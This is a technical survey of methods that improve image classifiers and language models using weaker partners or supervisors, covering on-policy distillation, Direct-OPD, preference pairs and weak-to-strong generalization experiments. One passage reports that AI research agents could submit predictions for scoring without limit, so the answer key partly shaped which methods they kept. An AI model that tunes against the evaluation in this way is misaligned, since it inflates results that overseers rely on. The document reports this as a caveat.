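The method extends to semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel of an image. For each image, the model with the lower loss is the teacher. One segmentation model's score on the usual measure of overlap with the correct regions rose from 51.3 to 51.8 after training with a partner that scored 47.7.

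### More than two models

With three or more models, the one that assigns the highest probability to an image's correct class teaches the others on that image. Jain and colleagues started with CoaT-lite-mini and PiT-XS, then added ResMLP-24 and DINOv2.

| Models in the group | CoaT-lite-mini | PiT-XS | ResMLP-24 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | +0.38 | +0.45 | | |
| Three | +0.46 | +0.48 | +0.15 | |
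| Four | +0.57 | +0.63 | +0.29 | +1.28 |

Each added model helped those already in the group, but the choice of partner may matter more than the number of partners. CoaT-lite-mini gained the same 0.57 points when it trained with DINOv2 alone. DINOv2 gained less in the group of four than in any of its pairs.

### What mutual training costs

Training two models together requires keeping both in memory and updating both. The teacher's outputs change throughout training, so one cannot compute them once and store them. The amount of extra computation depends on which model one wants to improve. Minami and colleagues calculated that training a small ResNet-32 together with a larger network takes about four times as much computation as training it alone. If the goal is to improve the larger model, adding the small one requires much less extra computation.

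Labels are the second requirement. Alballa and Canini tested plain mutual learning on their trained CIFAR-10 models. With labels, it worked better than plain distillation or partitioning when the teacher was weaker, but plain distillation tended to work better when the teacher was stronger. Without labels, mutual learning often lowered accuracy. The loss then contains only the divergence terms, which are zero whenever the two models agree, even if both are wrong. Not every image needs a label, though. Zhang and colleagues improved accuracy by adding unlabelled images to the divergence term while keeping the label loss on the labelled ones.

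Training on one task can also damage features useful for other tasks. Jain and colleagues raise this concern about DINOv2, which many people use as a starting point for other vision tasks, but they did not measure the damage. Anyone who needs those features should keep the original model and test the new one on the other tasks.

The fourth drawback is that the models grow more alike. *A Closer Look at Codistillation for Distributed Training* (2020) describes this as the aim of codistillation, which is meant to make the models compute the same function even if their parameters differ. Jain and colleagues measured the similarity of ViT-S and ViT-T embeddings with canonical correlation analysis, which finds combinations of one model's features that correlate most strongly with combinations of the other's. The average correlation over the top 100 pairs of combinations rose from 0.677 to 0.749.

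As the models become more alike, they have less to teach each other. The number of images that only one of ViT-S and ViT-T gets right fell by about a fifth, so a second round would start with fewer of them. In Li, Feng and colleagues' language-model experiment, averaging the parameters of two separately trained copies added 1.1 points to the better copy's score, but averaging two mutually trained copies added only 0.5.

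Mutual training does not remove every difference between models. Zhang and colleagues found that two mutually trained MobileNets still had visibly different features, and that ensembles of mutually trained networks beat ensembles of independently trained ones. Matching the features as well as the outputs lowered the pedestrian-matching score from 54.7 to 51.0, so it is better to match only the outputs.

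### When to use it

If running two models is affordable, an ensemble is the safer choice, and it usually gives a larger gain than mutual training.

Mutual training makes more sense when only one model can run at a time, labels are plentiful and the weaker model is also worth improving, for example because it will run on phones while the stronger one runs on a server. It is most promising when the two models learned from different data or by different methods. Even if only the stronger model matters, training a small partner takes little extra compute, and the average gains are larger with mutual training than with partitioning.

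One-way partitioning is better when there are no labels, when the weaker model must stay unchanged, or when several students will learn from the same stored outputs. It is also worth trying first on a model like SWSL-ResNeXt101, the most accurate in these tests, which gained more from partitioning with each of its two partners.

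## Using part of a weaker language model's signal to improve a stronger one

Partitioning and mutual training choose the images on which a student follows a weaker teacher. This is harder with a language model that solves mathematics problems, because one answer can run to thousands of tokens and a program can usually check only the final result. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 instead use part of the weak model's output. Most use either the change that a round of training made to a weak model or the difference between two weak models.

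A stronger student could gain from such a signal in several ways. The weak model may have complementary knowledge, meaning that it solves problems the student gets wrong (positive flips). It may pass on the effect of training that the student never received. Or the contrast between a better and a worse weak model may bring out more of what the student already knows.

### On-policy distillation

Ordinary distillation trains the student on text that it did not write. When the student later writes its own answers, it reaches partial answers unlike any in that text, and it has had no practice in continuing them. On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch by having the student write the training text. A "policy" is a model's output probabilities, seen as a rule for choosing the next token. Each step has three parts:

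1. The student writes an answer to a problem.
2. At every position in the answer, the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token.
3. The training program updates the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

With $s_t$ for the problem and everything the student has written before token $t$, the loss is the reverse KL divergence summed over the answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

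The student gets feedback on every token, even though the teacher generates no text. By contrast, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers usually provides one reward for the whole answer.

On-policy distillation's loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so a weak teacher can make a stronger student worse, as it can with image classifiers. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*. Their student was R1-Distill-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters that scores 56.7% on the AIME 2024 competition problems. Their teacher, JustRL-1.5B, scores 51.3%. On-policy distillation lowered the student's score to about 50%.

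A smaller teacher can help a larger student if the teacher is more accurate. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a 4-billion-parameter teacher that, after reinforcement learning on mathematics, averaged 48.8% on four sets of competition problems. The student, Qwen3-8B, improved from 17.0% to 46.5%. In both experiments, the student finished slightly below its teacher.

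### Direct On-Policy Distillation

JustRL-1.5B is the result of applying reinforcement learning to R1-Distill-1.5B, which scored only 28.5% on AIME 2024. The training therefore added almost 23 points, but the finished model still has the limits of a small one. Direct On-Policy Distillation, or Direct-OPD, tries to transfer the improvement without those limits. It compares the weak model's log-probabilities for an answer $y$ to a problem $x$ before and after the training:

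$$\Delta(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)$$

This policy shift is positive for answers that the training made more likely and negative for those it made less likely. Feng and colleagues use this shift as the student's reward.

To see why it can serve as a reward, suppose the weak model's training maximised a reward $r$ minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model:

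$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Define a candidate solution that multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this equation for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective turns the objective into

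$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best possible trained model is therefore $\pi^*$. Taking logarithms of its definition gives

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y) - \log Z(x)$$

The left side is the policy shift, and the right side is the reward divided by $\beta$, minus a number. That number is the same for every answer to the same problem, so it doesn't affect which answers the student should favour.

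The derivation assumes that training reached the exact optimum, which doesn't happen in real runs. It also works for almost any pair of models, because we can define a reward for which the second model is the ideal result of training the first. So the policy shift can serve as a reward, but the derivation doesn't show that it is a good one. The shift includes every side effect of the weak model's training, such as a change in answer length.

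The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the shift splits into one reward per token. Direct-OPD gives each token only its own reward, and considers only the tokens that the student itself rates as most likely. A penalty of strength $\alpha$ keeps the student near its own starting point. For a single token $v$, the ideal result is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(v) \propto \pi_{\text{student}}(v) \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(v)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

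Suppose only three tokens could come next in a half-finished solution, and $\alpha$ is 1.

| Next token | Weak model before | Weak model after | Reward | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.69 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| "So" | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.13 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| "Hence" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Training doubled the weak model's probability for "Wait", so the reward for that token is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Multiplying the student's probabilities by the ratios 2, 0.875 and 1 gives 0.60, 0.525 and 0.10, and dividing these by their sum gives the last column. The student's probability for "Wait" rises from 0.30 to 0.49. Plain on-policy distillation would have lowered it to 0.20, because the weak model still gives "Wait" a lower probability than the student does.

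Feng and colleagues applied the shift from JustRL-1.5B to three students.

| Student | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | AIME 2025 before | AIME 2025 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% | 58.3% | 36.8% | 43.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7% | 63.1% | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% | 77.6% | 65.6% | 68.8% |

The two larger students already beat the trained weak model on both tests and still improved. Each test has only 30 problems, so Qwen3-4B's 5.1-point gain on the 2024 test is about one and a half problems. All six changes are positive, though.

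The gains probably come from training that the stronger model could have received directly, rather than from knowledge that only the weaker model has. In one test, Feng and colleagues ran 100 steps of reinforcement learning on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and transferred the resulting shift to a 4-billion-parameter one. The larger model reached 63.5% on AIME 2025, the same score it reached when it was trained with reinforcement learning itself.

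The small model's main advantage was that it took less compute to train. Training R1-Distill-1.5B for 1,500 steps took about 160 hours on 32 GPUs, compared with 320 hours for R1-Distill-7B, and the transfer added about four hours on eight GPUs. For the same number of reinforcement-learning steps, R1-Distill-7B also scored higher with the transfer than with direct training. Feng and colleagues attribute this to small-model training being easier and more stable, though it could also mean that the small model learned something the large one had missed.

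The student can also reach a higher average without solving any new problems. If training raises its success rate on a problem from one half to three quarters, its average goes up even though it could already solve that problem.

### Three related methods

Yu and colleagues build an artificial teacher from three frozen models. They take the logits of the student's starting version and add the difference between a better and a worse weak model, multiplied by a strength $w$:

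$$z_{\text{teacher}} = z_{\text{student}} + w\,(z_{\text{better}} - z_{\text{worse}})$$

The student then learns from this teacher by on-policy distillation. In the three-token example, with $w = 1$ and the same weak models, the artificial teacher's probabilities are 0.49, 0.43 and 0.08, the same as the ideal result for Direct-OPD. The two methods have the same target when $w = 1/\alpha$, but Yu and colleagues also apply the idea to pairs that did not come from reinforcement learning.

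*Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies almost the same formula before any training, adding the weak models' difference to the student's logits as the student writes. A checking program discards the wrong answers, and ordinary fine-tuning on the rest produces a student that works without the weak models.

On-Policy Reverse Distillation, from Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, keeps the student's own reinforcement learning and uses the weak model only to adjust it. The student writes several answers to each problem, and a program checks them. An answer's advantage $A$ is positive if its reward is above the group's average and negative if it is below. At each token, the student's update to its logits is

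$$g = A\,(e_y - p)$$

where $p$ is the student's probabilities and $e_y$ is 1 for the token it wrote and 0 for the others. Let $d$ be the direction of the weak model's policy shift, centred so that its entries average zero and scaled to length one. The method then stretches the part of $g$ that lies along $d$:

$$\tilde{g} = g + \lambda\,(d \cdot g)\, d$$

In the three-token example, suppose the student wrote "Wait" in an answer with an advantage of 1. Then $g$ is (0.70, −0.60, −0.10) and $d$ is (0.81, −0.51, −0.30). With the default setting of $\lambda = 0.5$, the update becomes (1.06, −0.83, −0.23), so the push towards "Wait" is about 50% stronger. If the advantage is −1, every sign flips and the method strengthens the push away from "Wait" by the same amount. The weak model therefore changes only the strength of the push, because the checker sets its direction. The method phases in the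 strengthening for negative advantages over the early steps.

### Results compared

Park and colleagues compared three of these methods, using a trained 4-billion-parameter model to teach one with 8 billion. The tests were AIME 2024 and two kinds of puzzle, one about characters who either lie or tell the truth and one about transforming strings of letters. Except in the first two rows, each score is the average of five checkpoints (copies of the student saved at different points in training), so it reflects how fast the student learned as well as its final result.

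| Model or training method | AIME 2024 | Truth-tellers | Strings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 25.6% | 11.0% | 3.0% | 13.2% |
| Teacher | 42.5% | 57.5% | 32.0% | 44.0% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 46.6% | 54.2% | 35.5% | 45.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 46.9% | 55.0% | 35.1% | 45.7% |
| Direct-OPD | 35.0% | 49.2% | 29.2% | 37.8% |
| Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation | 53.0% | 59.5% | 35.2% | 49.2% |
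| On-Policy Reverse Distillation | 66.9% | 73.3% | 42.2% | 60.8% |

The teacher is smaller than the student but starts out far more accurate, so plain imitation does no harm. The comparison therefore tests how well a student learns from a better-trained small model, not whether it can learn from a less accurate one. Park and colleagues took the settings for Direct-OPD and Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation from the original papers. Both methods are sensitive to their settings, so the low score for Direct-OPD may partly reflect poor tuning.

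Unlike Direct-OPD and Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation, On-Policy Reverse Distillation requires checking the student's own answers throughout training, which gives it a further advantage. Reinforcement learning alone also uses these checks, so the 15-point lead over it must come from using the weak model's shift. That lead does not depend on the weak model knowing the answers, since the student reached about 88% on the truth-teller puzzles with a teacher that solved only 29%. As training went on, the shift and the student's own updates became closer to perpendicular, which left the method less and less to stretch. The weak model's training seems mainly to have helped the student learn faster.

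Yu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether less accurate models can improve a stronger one. They subtracted the logits of Qwen3-0.6B from those of Qwen3-4B and used the difference to improve Qwen3-8B. In mathematics, the two weaker models averaged 1.7% and 14.9%, and Qwen3-8B rose from 17.0% to 23.0%. Almost half of that gain came from one competition, where its score rose from 9.0% to 20.1%. On three programming tests, Qwen3-8B rose from 57.6% to 58.8%.

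No model in that experiment received new training beforehand, so there was no new training effect to transfer. The 4-billion-parameter model might have known some things the student didn't, but the subtraction isolates its differences from the smallest model, not from the student. A more natural explanation is that the student improves by moving further in the direction of the change from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues also examined the 1% of tokens that the difference favours most. In mathematics, 44% of these were in passages that analyse the problem and 13% in passages that plan the solution, compared with 33% and 9% of all tokens. The contrast therefore seems more likely to strengthen good working habits than to transfer missing facts.

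Another version uses the same 4-billion-parameter model in both roles, giving it a correct hint when it acts as the better model and a wrong hint when it acts as the worse one. The student gained only 1.4 points in mathematics and 1.1 in programming. The correct hints come from reference solutions, so this version also gives the student information from the answer key.

Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Base improved more when fine-tuned on correct answers it had written with guidance from two smaller models than on correct answers from the stronger Qwen3-14B. On three mathematics competitions, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 13.6% alone and 33.0% when a pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models guided its writing. Fine-tuning it on 2,623 correct guided answers raised its score to 36.1%. Qwen3-14B scored 43.3% and supplied 3,467 correct answers, but fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Base on those raised its score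 to only 33.1%. The guided answers were probably easier to learn from because they were closer to what Qwen3-4B-Base could already do.

The same weak pair raised the score of a student with 14 billion parameters from 25.9% to 41.6%. Training that student on its own unguided correct answers raised it to 32.6%. The guided run had 3,259 correct answers to train on and the unguided run had 922, which could explain part of the difference. When one student learned mathematics, programming and instruction-following together, this method averaged 47.1% and used 14.8 GPU-hours, while a version of Direct-OPD averaged 44.7% and used 108.4 GPU-hours.

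### Specialists that solve different problems

Unlike the methods described so far, the one in *Beyond the Best Teacher* (Lu, Chen and Tang, 2026) looks for problems that only the weak model can solve. However, Lu, Chen and Tang used teachers of the same size as the student. They trained four copies of Qwen3-1.7B one after another, all from the same starting point. The first copy trained on all the problems, and each later copy trained only on problems that no earlier copy had solved in more than half of its attempts.

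The student then learned by on-policy distillation. On each problem, only the teachers that solved it reliably took part, and those with higher success rates had more weight. If one teacher was clearly the best on a problem, an extra loss term preserved the tokens that teacher favoured more than the other teachers did.

The four teachers had different strengths. Choosing the best teacher for each problem after the fact gives an average of 31.3% over three families of mathematics competitions, compared with 28.5% when doing the same with four teachers trained on random quarters of the problems. Luck inflates both figures, since each teacher made only eight attempts at each problem and the choice favours whichever happened to do well.

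Little of this advantage reached the student. As with the ImageNet classifiers, complementary knowledge was much easier to find than to move into one model. With the same weighting of the competitions, the best single teacher scored 24.3% and the student 24.6%, so the student closed about 4% of the gap between the best single teacher and the best teacher for each problem. Lu and colleagues report closing 24% of the gap, but they use the best teacher for each competition, which is a lower target. Without the extra term, the student did slightly worse than the best single teacher. The student gained more in programming, where it scored 20.8% against the best teacher's 19.2%, and in following instructions, where it scored 28.5% against 26.7%.

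### What makes the shift unreliable

The difference between the trained and untrained weak models is uninformative for tokens to which both assign very low probability. Yang and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of one in a million under the trained model and one in a billion under the untrained one. Neither model is likely to generate it, but the ratio of 1,000 adds 6.9 to the student's logit at a guidance strength of 1. They therefore remove any increase to a token's logit unless at least one weak model gives the token a probability above a threshold. In programming, the guided student performed worse than the trained weak model without this rule and better with it.

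Long answers cause a similar problem because a strong student's text becomes less like anything the weak models would have written as the answer goes on. Feng and colleagues got stable results by training on only the first 2,000 tokens of each answer. After 40 steps, a student trained on 6,000 tokens averaged 45.6% on the two AIME tests, compared with 48.8% for one trained on 2,000. The longer training moved the student's outputs further in the direction of the weak model's shift, but this lowered its score.

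The penalty strength $\alpha$ controls how far the student moves. In the three-token example, the ideal probability for "Wait" is 0.68 when $\alpha$ is 0.5 and 0.37 when it is 2.5. The right value depends on how strongly the weak model's training held it to its starting point, which cannot be determined from the two checkpoints. Feng and colleagues found that the best fixed value differed between pairs of models. During training, they raise $\alpha$ by 1% when the average reward is positive and lower it by 1% when the average is negative. In some runs a high reward came with lower accuracy, so it was not a reliable sign of progress.

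The weak model's training may also have changed something irrelevant. On a puzzle about coloured cubes, Park and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had made the weak model's answers much shorter. Their student quickly learned to write short answers and then stopped improving at 52.5%. When they measured the shift from a checkpoint at step 30, after most of the shortening had happened, the student reached 89.5%. Higher scores for the weak model do not rule out such problems. Yang and colleagues used an early checkpoint for instruction-following because later ones scored higher but gave short, collapsed responses.

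Another weakness of On-Policy Reverse Distillation is that it can only stretch an update that already exists. If all of a student's answers to a problem are wrong, they get the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the weak model's shift has no effect. This happened with a 1.7-billion-parameter student that gave mostly invalid answers to the truth-teller puzzles. It stayed below 20%, while plain on-policy distillation from a larger teacher reached 40.5%.

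Adding one model's logits to another's requires a shared vocabulary, so that each position in the two lists of logits stands for the same token. Yu, Yang and Park and their colleagues used Qwen models as both student and teacher in all their experiments, so their results don't show how well a shift would transfer between models from different developers.

### Training against a weak model's mistakes

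*Weak-Driven Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the weak model as a source of plausible wrong answers. The method is motivated by the observation that fine-tuning improves a model little once it is nearly certain. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a wrong token's logit equals the probability the model gives that token, so a wrong token with a probability of 0.04 produces only a small correction.

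They take an earlier checkpoint of the same model as the weak model and mix the two sets of logits:

$$z_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\, z_{\text{strong}} + (1-\lambda)\, z_{\text{weak}}$$

The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy between the mixture's prediction and the true next token. Training updates both models with this loss, but only the strong one is kept afterward. Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$, the true token is "7", and the likely mistake is "8".

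| Token | Strong model | Weak model | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| "7" (correct) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| "8" | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Others | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The slope for "8" in the mixture is 0.16. The strong model contributes only half of the mixed logits, so its own slope is 0.08, still twice what it would be in ordinary fine-tuning. If the weak model had the same probabilities as the strong one, the mixture would have them too, and the strong model's slope would fall to 0.02. The argument therefore works only if the weak model is much less certain than the strong one.

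Chen and colleagues also choose which examples to train on, favouring those where the strong model is uncertain or the two models differ in certainty. The table compares the full method with ordinary fine-tuning for the same number of passes through the data, with results averaged over seven mathematics and four programming tests.

| Starting model | Mathematics, ordinary | Mathematics, mixed | Programming, ordinary | Programming, mixed |
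|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.4% | 56.3% | 39.0% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.2% | 69.1% | 48.5% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 66.9% | 72.8% | 53.8% | 56.2% |

These results come from single runs, and the training seems fairly noisy. In a separate test of mixing weights, where each score is the mean of three runs, the average was 73.6% at $\lambda = 0.58$, 69.7% at 0.6 and 72.7% at 0.7, with no obvious reason for the dip at 0.6. The gains are still consistent across models and subjects. On three mathematics tests with Qwen3-4B-Base, choosing examples alone added 1.9 points to the average, mixing alone added 3.8, and both together added 5.5.

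It is less clear whether the weak model's mistakes cause the gains. If they did, a frozen weak model should work at least as well as one that learns, because it keeps making its original mistakes. But the strong model finished at 63.2% on MATH-500 with a frozen weak model, compared with 68.8% when both learned. When the weak checkpoint was only 18 steps older than the strong one, scores fell to 48.4% on MATH-500 and 74.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, compared with 66.2% and 83.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. Smaller slopes should only slow learning, so a likelier problem is that the loss rewards a correct mixture, which does not guarantee that the strong model is correct alone.

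The strong model did not become more certain overall, as its average highest probability fell from 0.85 to 0.83 during the mixed training. Whatever the mechanism, the gain does not come from the weak model's correct answers, because the true token is always the target. The weak model changes how strongly the strong model learns from labels it already had.

### Preference pairs from two weak models

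A student can also learn from two complete answers when neither is as good as its own. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that the difference in quality between the answers can be enough. They use direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains a model on pairs of a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

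Here $\pi_0$ is the student before training and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. Each logarithm is a policy shift, which DPO links to reward in the same way as Direct-OPD. Direct-OPD computes a reward from a shift that has already happened, while DPO trains the student to shift so that the chosen answer gets the higher reward. The loss falls as the shift for the chosen answer grows relative to the shift for the rejected one, so the chosen answer only has to be better than the rejected one.

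Geng and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with an average over eight benchmarks.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen answers of weaker models | 56.1% |
| DPO with those answers and even weaker ones | 64.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the student's own answers | 62.7% |
| DPO with the student's answers chosen over a 3B model's | 64.3% |
| DPO with the 3B model's answers chosen over the student's | 63.2% |

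Fine-tuning on the weak answers lowered the student's score by 7.8 points, while using the same answers as half of a preference pair raised it by 0.6. The gains are small, but reversing the pairs in the last row turned a gain into a loss, so the improvement is not just a general effect of DPO.

When the student's own answers are the chosen ones, the training data contains nothing better than the student could already write. The gain must come from the contrast with the smaller model's answers, which strengthens what the student does differently. Positive flips, where the 3B model solves a problem that the student gets wrong, are harmful here because they teach the student to favour its own wrong answer. The method works only because helpful pairs outnumber them.

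The contrast between two answers indicates which way the student should change, but not how far. In a simpler experiment, Geng and colleagues used the number of bold headings in an answer as the measure of its quality. The student averaged 5.9 headings before training. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4, but DPO with three-heading answers chosen over two-heading ones raised it to 81.1, and the student made almost every word a new heading. DPO on pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect. Harmless differences between two weak models, such as a slightly longer or more formal style, could grow in the same way.

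Geng and colleagues also used the method to replace a stage in training Tülu 3, an openly documented 8-billion-parameter model. The original developers collected answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters and paid about $10,000 to have GPT-4o judge them. Geng and colleagues instead always chose Qwen 2.5 3B's answer over Qwen 2.5 1.5B's, without judging either. The resulting model matched Tülu 3's average score on 11 benchmarks.

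The 3B model may have passed some complementary knowledge to the student. It was no better than the student overall, but it could still have been right where the student was wrong, and its answers were always the chosen ones. The results fit at least as well with the student learning from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers. Once the chosen answers were not much worse than the student's own, the size of the gap between chosen and rejected answers mattered most. Geng and colleagues also prove, for logistic regression, that the difference between two weak teachers can improve a stronger student even when each teacher alone would mislead it.

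## Testing whether the gain is the supervisor's knowledge or the student's latent ability

When a student improves by training on a smaller supervisor's labels, the gain may come from elicitation of abilities the student already had, from complementary knowledge that lets it answer questions it would have got wrong even at its best, or from both. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses a mixed case, in which the supervisor contributes a specialised skill and the student's pretraining contributes harder skills that apply to many tasks.

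### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations' predictions differ most clearly on inputs that the strong elicited model (the student's base model fine-tuned on correct labels) gets wrong. If the gain is all elicitation, the trained student should do no better on those inputs than another run of the elicited model. The choice of supervisor should also matter little, as long as the labels indicate the right task, and a student with little pretraining should gain little. If the supervisor contributes knowledge, the student should learn some answers that the supervisor gets right and the elicited model gets wrong, and different supervisors should teach it different answers.

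The choice of measure also affects what a gain shows. A positive PGR (performance gap recovered) means the student beat its supervisor, which requires being right on some inputs where the supervisor was wrong. The student can't have copied those answers, so a positive PGR is evidence that it contributed something. Transfer gain is measured from the student's own accuracy before training, so it can come from the supervisor's knowledge or the student's latent ability. Burns and colleagues used PGR and favoured elicitation, while Goel and colleagues used transfer gain and argued that complementary knowledge also plays a part.

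### The original results

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. They tested the models on 22 language tasks with two possible answers, on chess puzzles in which the model must find the best move, and on the data used to train ChatGPT's reward model, which predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, though the margin varied widely.

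| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels |
|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when the models are close in size |
| Chatbot preferences | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |

The best evidence for elicitation came when Burns and colleagues added a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The labels were the same with and without the extra term, so the additional accuracy must have come from the student.

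Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although a larger network should be able to fit any set of labels more easily. On many tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on correct labels, so very little information was enough to bring out their latent ability.

Another result fits either explanation. A linear classifier trained on the student's internal activations with correct labels scored 72%, while fine-tuning the whole network on correct labels gave 82%. A classifier trained the same way scored 78% when the network had first been fine-tuned on weak labels. That fine-tuning made the right answers easier to read from the activations, but it could have done so by strengthening what the student already knew or by adding knowledge from the supervisor.

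To rule out help from examples of the task in pretraining text, Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, an early image classifier, label photographs for DINO models, which learn from images without class labels. PGR was still between about 0.4 and 0.6. But none of these tests separated out the inputs that the elicited model gets wrong, so the supervisor could still have contributed to the gain.

### Later replications

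The research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters (Qwen1.5) and a student of 8 billion (Llama 3). Every model was nearly perfect on four of the 25 datasets, and the student beat the supervisor on the other 21. The confidence term did better than the ordinary loss on 16 of these, which could be chance (p = 0.135). Training a fresh copy of the student on the first student's labels didn't consistently improve results either. EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks.

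That can't be true of every task. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used another small Qwen1.5 supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then searched for better methods and reached 0.97. The agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit, so the correct answers partly influenced which methods they kept.

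The agents' methods rely heavily on the student. One that reached 0.93 looks for a direction in the student's activations that separates true from false, then gives more weight to training examples where this direction agrees with the supervisor's label. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the second-best method scored 0.75 on checking mathematics solutions but lowered performance on checking code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method depends on the student's predictions before training, which are much less accurate for code. A related method did not significantly improve the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, which they attribute to weak preferences in the base model's outputs. We would expect these failures if the methods work by elicitation and the student has little ability to draw out, or has ability the method can't reach.

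A more direct test is to remove the supervisor. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes Llama 3 models on labels they generate themselves. These models did as well as models trained on correct labels at checking answers to school mathematics problems, judging whether statements are true, and comparing chatbot answers. So a student can sometimes reach the level of the strong elicited model without a supervisor, although a good supervisor might still take it further.

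Researchers can also vary the student's ability. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models. Students from early checkpoints failed to beat their supervisors, and success appeared fairly abruptly as pretraining progressed. This result fits elicitation, but it also fits a mixture of the two explanations, because a student with no ability of its own has nothing to combine with the supervisor's. Yao and colleagues also note that other theoretical work finds gains without pretraining under special conditions, such as strong regularization.

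### The Goel experiments

Goel and colleagues looked directly for the supervisor's contribution. Their supervisors were Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-2, and their students were Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Training each student with each supervisor on 15 language tasks took 180 runs. Each task had 5,000 test examples and 10,000 training examples, half for the supervisor and half for the student, as in the original setup. The student's loss included a version of the confidence term.

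| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training on weak labels | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Strong elicited model | 86.3% |
| Supervisor or strong elicited model right | 89.2% |

The student gained 7.4 points, and its PGR calculated from these averages is 0.46. The supervisor was smaller than the student but 4.1 points more accurate than the student was before training. This is partly because Goel and colleagues dropped three even smaller supervisors that, on some tasks, were less accurate than the starting student and made it worse. The results therefore apply to small models that are already better than the student at the task.

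The starting accuracy also depends on the measurement method. Goel and colleagues obtained the 75.1% by training a classification layer for the student, whereas the later training also adjusted the network. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, adjusting the whole network instead of fitting a linear classifier added 10 points when both methods used the same correct labels. Some of the 7.4-point gain could therefore come from adjusting the network rather than from anything specific to the supervisor.

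### Similarity and gain

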